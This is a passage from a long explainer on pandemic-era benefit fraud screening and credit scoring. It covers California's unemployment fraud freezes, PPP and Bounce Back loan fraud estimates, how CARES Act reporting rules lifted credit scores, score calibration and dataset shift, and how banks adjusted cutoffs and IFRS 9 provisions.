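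The department could have discovered the problem by asking a random 1,000 flagged claimants to verify their identities before it stopped any payments. If 55% had done so, the margin of error would have been about three percentage points. It had also had a warning from an earlier freeze. In late September it told Bank of America, which issues the benefit debit cards, to freeze 344,000 accounts. An outside consultant rated 72,000 of them as low risk, but by 10 December the department had verified only about 7,500 people. In October it had asked the bank to unfreeze all 344,000, but the bank refused, citing its duty to prevent fraud.

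Thomson Reuters has advertised that its software helped California prevent up to $60 billion in fraudulent claims, but the department's statement, reproduced in ABC30's *EDD failed to implement anti-fraud measures until it was too late*, gave that figure for all its tools together. In a later assessment, the department credited the Thomson Reuters tool, used in the December screen, with stopping 703,378 fraudulent claims worth $6.1 billion in 2020. That is about $8,690 a claim, very close to the $8,580 that someone on the average benefit would receive over a full 26 weeks. The department seems to have counted 26 weeks of benefits for each stopped claim, although many had already been running for months. The assessment notes that a proper test would compare the tool's flags with the final decision on each claim, but does not include that comparison.

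In January 2022 the department adjusted the rules to catch fewer legitimate claimants. A month later the Legislative Analyst advised lawmakers to end the contract, because most of the fraud had targeted federal programmes that had since closed. The Associated Press reported that Nancy Farias, the department's director, thought people were underestimating the amount of identity theft. The department kept the tool, but it now stops far fewer claims. It stopped 247,220 in 2021 and 50,725 in 2022, and the February 2025 edition of EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* gives 5,526 for the first nine months of 2024.

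No other state seems to have published a comparable count of claims stopped in the pandemic and later found genuine. This is less surprising given that a Labor Department watchdog, in a report covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Report chronicles missteps by state unemployment agencies that left millions in the lurch* (2021), found that states had failed to collect the data they needed to measure fraud at all. The closest comparison comes from Michigan, where an automated system called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of benefit claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015. When the state reviewed 22,427 of the system's findings made without human involvement, it reversed about 93% of them. MiDAS mostly judged whether people had misreported earnings, in a normal economy, so the two error rates measure different things.

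### Estimates of the total

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that fraud in US pandemic unemployment benefits totaled $100 billion to $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of everything paid (*Unemployment Insurance*, 2023).

The fraud estimate is a range because nobody has investigated most of the claims. The auditors took statistical samples and used imputation, which means filling in unknown outcomes from known ones. Suppose investigators check 400 random claims and find that 13% are fraudulent (both figures are invented). The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 / 400), or 3.3 percentage points. Applied to about $900 billion of benefits, that gives a range of $87 billion to $147 billion, even if the investigators judge every case correctly. Often they can't, because a claimant who doesn't reply may have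 committed fraud or may just have moved house.

Other official figures differ mainly because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $2.2 billion | Likely fraud in payment errors that the Labor Department found, without the four emergency programmes |
| $45.6 billion | Payments matching four warning signs, such as the Social Security numbers of dead people |
| Over $60 billion | The low end of the regular programme's 2021 fraud rate, applied to all benefits |
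| $191 billion | All improper payments, including honest mistakes |

The first comes from a GAO explanation of why the Labor Department's number was so low, and the third is an earlier estimate that GAO itself advised readers to treat with caution. The second and fourth come from the Labor Department's Inspector General, in September 2022 and February 2023. The Inspector General calculated the fourth by multiplying an estimated improper payment rate of 21.52% by about $888 billion of spending. Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reported that the Labor Department thought GAO's model "likely overestimates" fraud and objected to its sampling. The House Ways and Means Committee, under its Republican majority, cited outside experts who put fraud at $400 billion, which would be more than 40% of spending.

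California's figures depend just as much on how the state counts people who didn't respond. The state suspected $18.7 billion of fraud in the federal programmes and $1.3 billion in its own. The $1.3 billion includes people who never answered a request for identity documents, and the Legislative Analyst thought $100 million might be closer.

States had identified $5.3 billion of fraudulent overpayments by May 2023, according to GAO, and had recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of the estimated fraud. The usual five-year limit on prosecutions began to expire in spring 2025, and that March the House of Representatives voted to extend it to ten years.

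### Loans that lenders had little reason to refuse

Governments sent relief loans out through banks, which had screening systems and lending experience, but the loan terms left the banks with little to lose from fraud. The cutoff rule given earlier implies that the less a fraud costs a firm, the surer the firm should be before refusing a case. If the state covers the whole loss, a fraud costs the lender almost nothing, so it has no financial reason to refuse anyone. Banks still had legal duties to check identities and prevent money laundering.

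British firms could borrow between £2,000 and £50,000 through a Bounce Back Loan, up to a quarter of their self-certified turnover. Lenders made no credit or affordability checks, so they did not use their usual credit scores. The British Business Bank, the state body that ran the scheme, warned ministers about the fraud risk before it opened. When the scheme closed in March 2021, lenders had made about 1.5 million loans worth some £47 billion. In December 2021, the National Audit Office reported in *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* that the government expected borrowers not to repay £17 billion (37%). It attributed £4.9 billion to fraud.

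The fraud estimate is the less certain of the two, because a failed café and a company that never traded both stop repaying, and repayment records alone do not distinguish them. Tom Hayhoe, the government's Covid counter-fraud commissioner, reported in December 2025 that fraud and error had cost £10.9 billion across all of Britain's pandemic support schemes.

The US Paycheck Protection Program lent about $800 billion to small firms. A loan was worth two and a half months of payroll, and the government forgave it if the firm spent most of it on wages. Lenders earned a fee, initially 5% on the smaller loans. They bore no credit losses and could rely on what borrowers certified.

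In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2023), John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan, finance researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, searched loan records for signs of misreporting. They looked for businesses missing from state registers, several businesses at one home address, and job numbers that conflicted with those the same firm had reported to another relief programme. They also calculated the salary each loan implied. A loan of $20,800 for one employee implies a salary of $99,840 (20,800 / 2.5 × 12), which is implausible for a business such as a nail salon.

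Suspicious loans were concentrated at certain fintech lenders, online firms that took applications through software with little personal contact. Fintech lenders' rate of suspicious lending in 2021 was four times the rate at the start of the programme. The government forgave suspicious loans about as often as others. In a 2021 draft, the researchers counted 1.8 million loans with at least one warning sign, about 15% of all loans, worth $76 billion.

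These warning signs do not prove fraud, since two honest sole traders can share a house. Some difference between lenders is also expected, because fintech lenders served many small firms that had no relationship with a bank. But the researchers checked their main indicators against seven others and found the same concentration. In 2023 the Small Business Administration's Inspector General estimated potential fraud at $64 billion in the programme and $136 billion in the agency's separate programme of direct disaster loans. The agency replied that fraud across the two programmes was probably about $36 billion.

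### Would stricter checks have been better?

Stricter checks could have reduced these losses but would also have delayed payments to genuine claimants. Let F be the money that a check keeps from thieves, G the money it delays for genuine claimants, and h the harm, in dollars, of delaying one dollar. The check is worthwhile if F > h × G, so it breaks even at h = F / G.

These rough calculations use California's figures. The two December rows compare stopping payments immediately with the Legislative Analyst's alternative of giving 30 days' notice, treated here as four weeks at $330. The last row assumes that a caught fraud saves $17,400, the average the department paid on the suspicious claims it paid, and that review delays 499 honest claimants by three weeks.

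| Check | F | G | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the identity safeguard, April to August 2020 | $1 billion | $490 million | 2.04 |
| December stop, if everyone who failed to verify was a thief | $660 million | $792 million | 0.83 |
| December stop, if only the 67,000 were | $88 million | $792 million | 0.11 |
| Manual review, per 500 flagged claims | $17,400 | $494,000 | 0.04 |

Someone who borrows at 20% a year to cover a four-week delay loses about 1.5 cents per dollar, but someone who loses their home because of the delay loses far more than the benefit was worth. Nobody has measured the average harm. Keeping the identity safeguard looks right unless each delayed dollar typically did two dollars of harm. Manual review looks wrong if each delayed dollar did more than four cents of harm, before counting staff wages. Whether the December stop was right depends on who the claimants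 who didn't respond were.

The table omits two opposing effects of checks. They discourage some thieves from applying, which favours strictness, but they also drive out eligible people, who then lose the money altogether. The department disqualified 3.4 million claims for missing documents while each of its field offices held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 of these claimants appealed, and 78% of them won. People with strong cases were presumably more likely to appeal, so that rate can't be applied to the rest. Still, as many as 1 million workers may have wrongly lost benefits, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022).

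Checks that barely delay honest applicants, if at all, are easier to justify. Paying new claimants each week while holding back their arrears would have prevented any payment on most of the 77,000 doubtful claims. Checking claims against prison records delays almost nobody who is entitled to benefits. For Bounce Back Loans, the equivalent was a shared list of borrowers to stop the same firm from borrowing twice. Lenders did not have one until early June 2020, a month after the scheme opened, when they had already approved more than £20 billion of loans.

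## Consumer credit scores during payment holidays

Lenders of Bounce Back Loans didn't need credit scores because the state covered the losses. Banks making ordinary loans had no such cover and kept using scores for cards, cars and mortgages throughout 2020. Their models had barely changed, but the records behind them had, because Congress told American lenders to report many borrowers who weren't paying as if they were. Average scores then rose while unemployment was at its highest since the Great Depression.

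### How payment history becomes a score

Every month a lender sends the credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion in the United States) an update on each account, with the balance, the credit limit or original loan amount, the payment due and a status. The status is "current" if the borrower is up to date, and otherwise shows how late the borrower is, in steps of 30 days. When a lender writes off a debt as a loss, it reports the account as charged off. Scoring companies such as FICO and VantageScore turn these files into scores.

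To build a score, developers take credit files from a past date, look up who fell seriously behind in the next 24 months, and weight each fact by how well it predicted this. Payment history counts most, at 35% of a FICO score according to FICO's *Student loan borrowers at risk of delinquency when payments resume*. The amount owed comes next, especially utilization, the share of a card's limit that the borrower is using.

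A credit scoring model uses the monthly payment status that lenders report in two ways. Statuses up to the scoring date are its most important input, and statuses over the following two years are the outcome it predicts. A law that changes how lenders report the status therefore changes both. A borrower who stopped paying in April 2020 under an agreed holiday kept a clean history and also counted as a good outcome for her 2019 score.

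### What the CARES Act required

The rule, in *§ 1681s–2* of the U.S. Code, covers any "accommodation" that a lender grants to someone affected by the pandemic, such as a deferred payment, a partial payment or a change to the loan's terms. If the account was current beforehand and the borrower keeps to the new terms, the lender must continue to report it as current. If the account was already behind, the lender must keep reporting the same status during the accommodation, unless the borrower catches up, in which case it must report the account as current. The rule does not cover charged-off accounts.

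The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, worked through the consequences in the CFPB's *Consumer Reporting FAQs Related to the CARES Act and COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022). For a borrower who makes no payments for three months, they come to this:

| Account at the start | Status after three months without relief | Status after a three-month holiday |
|---|---|---|
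| Current | 90 days late | Current |
| 30 days late | 120 days late | 30 days late |
| 30 days late, but new loan terms clear the arrears | Not applicable | Current |

After the holiday ended, the lender could not mark the skipped months as missed. It could not just add a code meaning "affected by a disaster" to the old status either. The CFPB also warned lenders against reporting a whole product line, such as all their car loans, as being in forbearance when the customers had not asked for it.

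Congress required relief on only two kinds of loan. Borrowers with federally backed mortgages could get it by asking and stating that the pandemic had caused them hardship, and the government automatically suspended payments on the student loans it held. Card issuers and car lenders decided for themselves whether to offer relief. But once a lender granted it, the reporting rule applied. The rule lasted until August 2023, 120 days after the national emergency ended on 10 April.

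Some credit records improved during payment relief instead of staying frozen at their earlier status. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) covered New York Fed research which found that about 8% of borrowers entering mortgage forbearance were already behind. Lenders afterwards reported the vast majority of borrowers in relief as current. New loan terms can lawfully make a delinquent borrower current, but the bank's economists concluded that users of credit bureau figures on mortgage delinquency should view them "cautiously".

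### The British payment freeze

Britain achieved a similar result without legislation. In March 2020 the country's three main credit reference agencies introduced an "emergency payment freeze", under which lenders kept a borrower's status unchanged for the length of an agreed payment holiday. Someone who was two payments behind when a holiday began in March was still reported as two payments behind in June. In its guidance, the FCA told lenders not to report a worse status because of a holiday.

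British payment holidays lasted three months, and borrowers could extend them to six. All had to end by 31 July 2021, two years before the American rule expired. Borrowers who still couldn't pay when their holiday ended moved to ordinary help from their lender, which could appear on their credit files.

The FCA also reminded borrowers that credit files were not a lender's only source of information. A lender could ask applicants about payment holidays or look at the income going into their bank accounts. It might also notice that a mortgage balance had stopped falling, even if the account's status was frozen.

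### Why scores rose

Economists at the Boston Fed used the balance test on American data. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, took a 5% sample of US borrowers with their household members and marked a household as non-paying if its lender reported it as current but its mortgage or car loan balance had not fallen for three months. They also tracked household scores, which had averaged about 712 since 2018. The average rose by seven points between March and September 2020, and the gains went mostly to people with low scores:

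| Position among households | Score in December 2019 | Gain, March to September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 534 | 16 |
| 25th percentile | 650 | 9 |
| Median | 732 | 5.5 |
| 75th percentile | 792 | 3 |
| 95th percentile | 824 | Almost none |

After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, scores took three years to make the same relative gain as they did early in the pandemic. The pandemic rise continued more slowly into 2021. The 10th percentile score rose from 535 in early 2020 to 561 in the second quarter of 2021, then fell to about 550 by the third quarter of 2023 (Philadelphia Fed, 2024). Average scores held up for longer than this suggests. VantageScore's average was 701 in March 2023, 4.5 points higher than a year earlier.

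Many lenders price loans by credit score tier, so a modest gain can matter a lot to a borrower near a boundary. In the CFPB's *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 43% of people with subprime scores (580 to 619) moved up at least one tier within a year, compared with 37% in the decade before. The share who dropped to the lowest tier fell from 26% to 22%.

Mortgage relief explains little of the rise in average scores. Kowalik and colleagues estimated that missing a first quarter of mortgage payments lowered the score of a household with no other arrears by 13.7 points in 2019, but by only 0.9 points in 2020 if its lender still reported it as current. These households benefited, but they made up less than 2% of the sample, so even a 13-point penalty for each would have reduced the average gain between March and June only from 4.4 points to about 4.1. The true penalty may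 be larger than 13.7 points, because a balance can stay flat for reasons other than missed payments. The study also left out student loans, where payments were suspended automatically and for far more people.

Lower card balances mattered more. Congress sent most adults up to $1,200 in spring 2020, when there were fewer places to spend it. If the cardholder who owes $3,000 put her $1,200 towards the debt, her utilization would fall from 60% to 36%. Kowalik and colleagues found that a ten-point fall in utilization was associated with a nine-point rise in score, so her score would rise by about 22 points. They estimated that lower utilization explained around 30% of the second-quarter rise in scores for the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40% to 45% for the others. These shares are rough, because the same change in utilization was associated with a difference of only 3.3 or 3.4 points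 among mortgage holders who had skipped payments.

The stimulus probably mattered most for poorer households. Their spending had returned to its January level by the end of June, but their card balances stayed down, which suggests they were paying off more than before. Richer households were still spending 12.5% less than in January.

The accuracy of people's new scores depends on why their balances fell. In an ordinary year, people clear a card because they earn more or spend less, and they often keep that up. If a lower balance had predicted repayment as well in 2020 as it did in 2018, only the distribution of balances would have changed (covariate shift), and the scores would have been right. But a balance that falls because of one government payment and closed shops is weaker evidence that the person will repay next year, and a model fitted to 2018 data gives it the same weight as any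 other low balance.

### Rank ordering without calibration

A score can go wrong in its level while its order survives. Take three invented score bands of 10,000 borrowers each. The first two columns of default rates below show what the lender expected and what happened during the relief, and the last one supposes that defaults later rise to one and a half times the expected rate:

| Score band | Expected | During relief | After relief |
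|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Middle | 6% | 3% | 9% |
| Low | 15% | 7.5% | 22.5% |

The high band is always the safest and the low band always the riskiest, so the rank ordering holds. Analysts usually measure rank ordering with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. Here it is 0.704 on the expected rates, 0.696 during the relief and 0.713 after it, so a lender watching only the AUC would see little change.

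The lender's profits would look very different. Say it earns $50 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $950 on one that defaults. By the earlier cutoff rule, it should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 50 / (50 + 950), or 5%. It therefore turns away the middle band, whose expected default rate is 6%. During the relief, that band would have earned $20 a loan, or $200,000 on 10,000 loans. If the lender therefore accepts the next 10,000 middle-band applicants just as the relief ends, it loses $40 a loan, or $400,000.

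Correcting the level can be easy if every band moves in proportion. Multiplying each borrower's odds of default by 0.48 turns the expected rates into 1.0%, 3.0% and 7.8%, almost exactly what happened. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found a similar pattern in real loans from before the pandemic. They fitted models to loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on its 2016 loans. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, yet the models ranked borrowers about as well as before, and a single adjustment to the odds removed most of the error. However, they calculated the adjustment from the actual 2016 defaults, which a lender making decisions in 2016 would not have had.

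### Default rates during and after the relief

During the relief, US borrowers defaulted less often than earlier borrowers with the same scores. VantageScore's *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”* (2023) compares groups scored at different dates, each followed for two years. Within score bands, default rates were much higher for people scored in March 2009 than for those scored in September 2017, and they fell again for the 2018 and 2019 groups. People scored in September 2020 still defaulted less often than the 2017 and 2018 groups. VantageScore says the rate was beginning to rise and does not say it was lower than the 2019 group's, so 2019 was probably the low point. It published the rates only as a chart.

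Mortgage default rates also stayed low. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, fitted models to US mortgages from 2015 and 2016 and tested them on loans from 2020 and 2021. The models summarise each loan's monthly history under a constraint that a worse record can never lower the predicted risk. Default means falling 90 days behind at any point in the two years after the loan's first anniversary. Between 0.83% and 0.89% of the earlier loans defaulted, compared with 0.68% of the 2020 loans and 1.00% of the 2021 loans. In the paper's data on the previous crisis, the rate rose from 1.3% for 2004 loans to 9.8% for 2007 loans. A forecast that assumed mortgage defaults would follow unemployment, which reached 14.8% in April 2020, would have been far too high.

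Tan's result covers a fairly sheltered group, because the outcome period for a 2020 loan began only in 2021, after the worst of the job losses. Tan excludes people who borrowed from 2017 to 2019, the most exposed group in spring 2020, because their two-year outcome windows straddled the start of the CARES Act and their outcomes could not be compared with earlier ones. Tan also warns that forbearance changed how lenders recorded distress, but does not assume which way this biases the rates.

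Tan also tested whether a model coped better when it included unemployment and house prices. This raised the AUC by about 0.017 on loans owned by the mortgage agency Fannie Mae that went through the 2007–2009 crisis. The gain was about 0.005 on Fannie Mae's pandemic loans, and there was no clear gain on those of its sister agency, Freddie Mac. It makes sense that economic data helped less when the economic collapse did not carry through to repayments.

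Defaults did rise where borrowers had less protection. In *Shadow Banking in a Crisis*, Zhengyang Bao and Difang Huang (2021) compared Chinese borrowers' loans from banks and fintech companies before and after the outbreak. Delinquency tripled on the fintech loans but did not change significantly on the bank loans. People with both kinds of debt paid the bank first. Some of the increase must come from a change in customers, because the fintech companies lent more readily to new and financially strained borrowers after the outbreak. Still, the same person could be a good risk for one lender and a bad risk for another, which a single score per person cannot reflect.

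### The Brazilian data

Most of these comparisons look only at outcomes. The Brazilian study *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure how much of the change was in the inputs and how much in the link between inputs and outcome. It used monthly records on a million people from Experian's Latin American data laboratory, from August 2019 to May 2020. The study sampled 20,000 people a month and kept the five most useful inputs, which concerned punctual payment of card bills, the number of active contracts and the sums involved. The outcome was whether the person would be 30 days late with a payment within the next three months.

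Their method relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If P₁ is the old distribution and P₂ the new one, it is the average, over the new data, of log(P₂ / P₁). It is zero when the two are identical. Because P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x), the logarithm splits the total change into two parts that add up:

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x)

KL(x) measures the change in the inputs, and KL(y|x) measures the change in the outcome for given inputs. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate KL(x, y) and KL(x) by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, nothing has changed. They then subtract KL(x) from KL(x, y) to get KL(y|x).

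Total shift and input shift both grew from the start of the series. Maia Polo and colleagues did not find this surprising, since people's use of credit varies with interest rates, holidays and other factors. From February 2020 the two curves diverged, and changes in the outcome made up a larger share of total shift. The February outcomes cover the following three months, so they include the first weeks of the pandemic in Brazil. The researchers speculate that help from banks and credit bureaus, such as longer payment terms and lower interest rates, caused the change.

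This is a rare direct measurement of concept drift in credit during the pandemic. The divergence has no sign, so it does not show whether late payments became more or less common. Its size is also hard to translate into money. In the invented example, if the relief halves every band's default rate and the mix of borrowers moves from equal thirds to 50% high, 30% middle and 20% low, the input part is 0.069 and the outcome part only 0.010. The outcome part is small because defaults are rare, so even halving them changes the overall distribution little, although the lower default rates are what made the middle band profitable.

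### The argument over score inflation

In 2022 and 2023, with most relief over and prices rising, American lenders saw more missed payments from borrowers with good scores. Some analysts called this "score inflation", meaning that a score of 720 carried more risk than it used to. Cristian deRitis of Moody's Analytics told Financial Advisor that there was "more consumer credit risk in the system than lenders may have assumed".

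Rikard Bandebo, VantageScore's chief product officer, rejected the idea of score inflation in the 2023 article, arguing that people were confusing a rise in average scores with a change in the risk at each score. The risk at a score of 720 has always gone up in bad times and down in good ones, he wrote, whereas inflation tends to persist. A lender who distrusted all high scores would shut out millions of people in sound financial health. But he also wrote that default rates were rising at every score and that many people whose scores had improved because of the relief would probably not keep the gains. He and his opponents largely agree about the facts but disagree about whether to call them inflation.

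Who carries the extra risk matters much more to a lender. If harder times have raised the risk for everyone with a score of 720, the lender can raise its cutoff and leave the ordering alone. If the extra risk belongs mainly to people who reached 720 recently, applicants with the same score carry different risks, and no cutoff will separate them.

The credit bureau TransUnion found evidence for this kind of misplacement. People who took out new cards or unsecured personal loans in the third quarter of 2021 after a recent jump in score fell behind about as often as borrowers with scores 25 points lower had before the pandemic. On car loans the gap was 10 points. With a 25-point gap, borrowers with a score of 675, prime in the CFPB's tiers, would fall behind about as often as near-prime borrowers with a score of 650 had. But the comparison with 2017 and 2018 also captures the effect of rising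 prices and interest rates, which everyone who borrowed in late 2021 went on to face. A cleaner test would compare the recent climbers with people who borrowed in the same quarter and had held the same score for years.

Michele Raneri, a vice president at TransUnion, still maintained that scores "continue to perform extremely well" at rank ordering. Her claim is consistent with the score changes, because moving a minority of borrowers by 25 points hardly affects the order of the whole population. But such a shift matters a great deal near a cutoff, where lenders make their hardest decisions.

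Earlier figures from the same company had suggested the opposite. *Most Borrowers in Hardship Programs Improved Their Credit Scores, Study Finds* (CU Times, 2021) reported that the company followed new card accounts for six months. Of the borrowers who had left a hardship programme, 4.8% missed at least one payment, compared with 4.9% of those still in one and 5.1% of those who had never joined. Among subprime borrowers, the rate was lowest for those who had left, at 7.4%, compared with 8.5% for those who had never joined. But six months is a short time to judge a score that predicts 24 months ahead, and stimulus money was still reaching households during that period.

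In PYMNTS's *NY Fed Research Says Mortgage Forbearance Skews Credit Scores*, New York Fed economist Andrew Haughwout doubted that credit scores were much help to lenders in judging whether people in forbearance would be able to repay later. His colleague Wilbert van der Klaauw had seen no surge in applications from people whose scores had risen, and thought they might not have noticed the increase. The risk from misleading scores would have been greater if these people had all sought loans at once.

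Default rates by score band can also rise because borrowers move between bands, even if nobody's risk changes. The Federal Reserve (2024) compared the third quarters of 2019 and 2023 in 20-point bands. Delinquency had risen most in the lowest bands, whose balances had also shrunk most, probably because borrowers had migrated upwards. Migration alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a low band holds 80 people with a 20% risk of default and 20 with a 10% risk, and a high band holds 100 people with a 4% risk. The bands' default rates are 18% and 4%. If the 20 safer people move up, the low band's rate rises to 20% and the high band's to 5%, although the total number of defaults is still 22.

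The timing is consistent with upward score migration contributing to the rise in card delinquency. The St. Louis Fed's *The Role of Credit Scores* tracked the share of people who had recently climbed to a score of 600 or more. That share rose between the second quarter of 2021 and the end of 2022, reflecting gains made at the height of the pandemic, and was back at its old level by the second quarter of 2023. After the 2007–2009 recession, the share rose more slowly and did not drop sharply afterwards. These data don't measure how much of the extra delinquency came from people whose scores had recently climbed.

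### Student loans return to the files

The longest payment holiday, on federal student loans, also hid the most about borrowers' ability to pay. The government suspended payments in March 2020 and extended the suspension repeatedly until the autumn of 2023. Lenders reported loans not already in default as current and in repayment rather than in forbearance, which the CFPB thought had probably raised the scores of people who were behind before the pandemic. For three and a half years, no federal student loan could become newly delinquent on a credit file, whatever the borrower's finances.

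Student loan payments came due again in October 2023. According to the Education Department, about 40% of borrowers with a payment due that month had not made it by mid-November. The department did not report missed payments to credit bureaus for a further year, until 30 September 2024. Payments missed in October 2024 became 90 days late in January 2025, when serious delinquencies on student loans began to reappear on credit reports.

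In the New York Fed's quarterly reports on household debt, the share of student debt at least 90 days late jumped from less than 1% at the end of 2024 to 7.7% in the first quarter of 2025 and 10.2% in the second, close to the roughly 11% of late 2019. It was 9.4% in the third quarter. Few of these borrowers can have first run into trouble in the winter of 2024–25. Most of the jump came from problems that began in 2023 or earlier and entered the record all at once. The count was still incomplete, because millions of borrowers were in forbearance while courts considered a disputed repayment plan.

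Newly delinquent student borrowers lost far more than the 13.7 points that Kowalik and colleagues had estimated for a missed quarter of mortgage payments. The New York Fed's economists calculated that more than 2.2 million of these borrowers lost over 100 points in the first quarter of 2025, and that more than a million lost at least 150. Bandebo had predicted in June 2023 that the end of the student loan pause would bring lower scores and many more delinquencies for millions of people. A lender that gave one of these borrowers a car loan in 2022, based on a score of 700, would have found no sign of this risk in the credit file.

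## How lenders and bank supervisors adjusted credit models

Lenders had to decide within weeks whom to lend to, and at the end of each quarter how much to set aside for loans that might go bad, but it would take two years to find out how their 2020 scores had performed. That spring, bank supervisors encouraged banks to override their own models, which they normally want banks to do as rarely as possible.

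### The Bank of England's survey

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning, meaning models that learn patterns from data. Bholat and colleagues analysed replies from 26 banks, 17 of them British, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine banks, about 35%, reported a negative effect on their models' performance.

This is the best survey evidence available, but it is limited. The banks rated each effect on a scale from large and negative to large and positive, and model performance was one item in a list that also covered funding, hiring and remote working. The survey did not collect error rates or separate credit models from those for fraud or customer service, so a bank whose chatbot performed poorly could have given the same answer as a bank whose mortgage model was badly wrong. Many British borrowers could still take payment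 holidays that August, so banks could hardly know whether their default forecasts were wrong.

Bholat and colleagues thought the likely cause was the sudden movement in unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which forced banks to recalibrate both traditional and machine learning models. In a shorter account of the survey, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), Bank of England staff recommended checking models continuously instead of relying on one-off validation. The headline in the trade publication Finextra, *Bank machine learning models hit hard by Covid*, overstates findings based on nine answers on a rough scale. Half of the banks said machine learning had become more important to their future operations, and none said it had become less so.

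### Higher cutoffs and lower limits

A lender can change its credit score cutoff immediately, without waiting for the new data on whether borrowers repay that it needs to recalibrate a model. On 14 April 2020 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, began requiring a credit score of at least 700 and a 20% deposit from most new mortgage customers.

The invented lender that earns $50 on a repaid loan and loses $950 on a default illustrates the reasoning. Borrowers with a 4% chance of default bring in an average of $10 each. If the lender fears that a recession will multiply defaults by 1.5, it puts their risk at 6% and expects to lose an average of $10 on each. It therefore raises its minimum score to exclude everyone whose normal risk is above 3.3%. If relief programmes instead halve the normal default rate, each 4% borrower it turned away would have earned it an average of $30. As with a wrongly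 blocked card payment, this mistake will never appear in the lender's records.

Lenders had few better signals to use. The CFPB's *The Early Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Consumer Credit* found that the reported rate of new delinquencies on mortgages, car loans, student loans and credit cards fell between March and June 2020, after being flat or rising gradually for the year before. Because payment records looked reassuring even as employment collapsed, the obvious remedy was to ask applicants about their jobs and income. European supervisors later suggested similar checks on existing borrowers, including their current account transactions, the sector they worked in and any state support they received.

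Scoring companies offered another remedy. In June 2020 FICO launched its Resilience Index, which runs from 1 to 99 and gives higher numbers to borrowers who are more sensitive to a downturn than others with the same credit score. If the 4% band contained two equal groups, and their default rates in a recession would be 3% and 9%, refusing the whole band would avoid an average loss of $10 a loan. Refusing only the sensitive group would avoid a loss of $40 on each of its loans and keep a profit of $20 on each of the others. But such an index has to be built on data from earlier downturns, and 2020 differed from those. The people who lost their jobs were disproportionately waiters, shop staff and hotel workers, and many of them received far more help than the unemployed had in 2009.

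Some card issuers also cut existing customers' limits. This reduces what a lender can lose, but it can also make the customer look riskier to others. If a cardholder owes $3,000 on a $5,000 limit and the issuer cuts the limit to $4,000, her utilization rises from 60% to 75%. Based on the relationship Kowalik and colleagues found, that increase would be associated with a credit score about 13 points lower, even though she has not spent more or missed a payment.

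Horvath, Kay and Wix (2021), in *The COVID-19 Shock and Consumer Credit*, used card data that large banks report to the Federal Reserve to separate what borrowers did from what lenders did. Balances stayed low after spending began to recover in May, much as Kowalik and colleagues found for poorer households. Horvath, Kay and Wix also found that the number of new cards fell sharply, particularly for risky borrowers, and that interest rates rose on new cards issued to less creditworthy people. Banks would have had no reason to charge more if people had just wanted fewer cards, so the fall in new cards together with higher rates suggests that lenders were pulling back.

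For existing cards, borrowers' own decisions seem to explain more. *The COVID-19 shock and consumer credit* (2023), the journal version of the study, reports that a higher local case count reduced both card spending and card repayments, and that the two effects cancelled out, leaving borrowing unchanged. The economists' VoxEU column, *COVID-19 shock and consumer credit*, suggests that riskier borrowers cut back less because more of their spending goes on necessities such as food and utilities.

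### How a forecast becomes a provision

Banks also had to estimate losses on the loans they had already made. The money they set aside for this is a provision, and it comes straight out of profit. Under the old accounting rules, a bank recorded a loss only after it had evidence of trouble. Standard setters replaced that approach after the 2007–2009 crisis, as the BIS's *Expected loss provisioning under a global pandemic* (2020) explains, because it tended to deepen booms and busts. Since 2018 the international standard, IFRS 9, has required banks in Europe and many other places to provide for losses they expect. For each loan the calculation is, in its simplest form:

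expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed

Economic forecasts affect the estimated probability of default. A bank's economists write several scenarios for GDP, unemployment and house prices, and give each one a weight. An equation fitted to data from past years turns each scenario into a probability of default for each future year. The bank then calculates the loss under each scenario and takes the weighted average.

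IFRS 9 also sorts loans into three stages. In Stage 1, the bank counts only the losses it expects from defaults in the next twelve months. A loan moves to Stage 2 when its risk has risen significantly since the bank made it, and the bank then counts expected losses over the loan's remaining life. Stage 3 is for loans that have gone bad. A loan normally moves to Stage 2 when payments are more than 30 days late, and is normally considered in default when they are 90 days late.

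Take an invented book of £1 billion in five-year loans, on which the bank loses 40% of the debt in each default. To keep the sums simple, ignore interest and repayments:

| Assumed default rate | Losses counted | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Next twelve months | £4 million |
| 3% next year | Next twelve months | £12 million |
| 3% next year, 2% the year after, then 1% | Whole life | £31 million |
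| 3% in every year | Whole life | £57 million |

A bank that gives the third row a weight of 60% and the fourth a weight of 40% would set aside about £41 million.

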